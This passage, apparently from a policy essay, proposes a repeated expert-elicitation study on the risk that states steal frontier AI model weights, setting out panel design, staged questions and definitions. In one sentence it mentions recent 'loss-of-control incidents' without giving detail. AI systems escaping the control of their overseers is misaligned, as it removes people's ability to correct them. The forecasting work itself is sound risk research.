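The panel should include people with different stakes. Developers' security staff know the defences, former intelligence officers know the attackers, and insurers lose money if they set the risk too low or too high. Superforecasters know less but usually have no stake in the answer. All should declare who employs and funds them, and whether they own shares in an AI company or sell security. The organisers could then publish each group's results separately. Readers should know if people who sell security say 40% and everyone else says 10%, even though the gap wouldn't prove who is right.

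Earlier projects have used parts of this design. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which examined how AI helps criminals write malicious software, invited twenty experts and published every estimate anonymously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and asked for some forecasts under several scenarios of AI progress. A study of weight theft could similarly ask for estimates of the risk if every developer reached a higher security level, or if attackers had much better AI tools.

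It should ask about each stage separately. The following questions would cover one developer over one year:

- How likely is a state to make a serious attempt to copy the weights of its best model?
- If a state tries, how likely is it to get a complete, usable copy?
- If it succeeds, how likely is the developer or a government to notice within a year?
- If one of them notices, how likely is the public to hear of it within another year?
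- If the public hears of it, how likely is a government to name the state responsible?

Definitions matter as much as the questions. The Manifold contract on Russian theft has only three traders, but its rules are a good example to follow. They set minimum sizes for the model and the developer, count a partly trained model only if at least 70% of its training is complete, and exclude theft of code or training data alone. They also list the governments, companies and newspapers that can establish who did it, and specify what happens if the victim denies the theft.

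The same experts should answer all the questions. Murray and colleagues kept one group for each of their cyber-risk models because estimating one part helps people estimate the others. Experts should also estimate the chance of theft directly, so that the organisers can compare it with the product of the first two stages. An expert whose direct estimate is 20% but whose stages multiply to 2% can look for a route they left out or a step they judged too low. A range for each stage would show which one contributes most to the uncertainty, and therefore where further research would help most. SaferAI calculated these contributions for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

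Finally, the organisers should repeat the study on fixed dates with the same wording. In the institute's announcement, Tkeshelashvili said that the recent loss-of-control incidents had all happened after her survey closed and would surely have influenced its results. Forecasts of AI's abilities also go out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026, but newer models had already scored much higher by the time the institute published the forecast.

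A round every six months would be frequent enough to catch such changes. If the organisers ran new rounds only after alarming news, the published estimates would mostly reflect how people feel just after a breach. The organisers should also keep every forecast for decades, since a defector or a declassified document may later reveal a theft that nobody noticed at the time.
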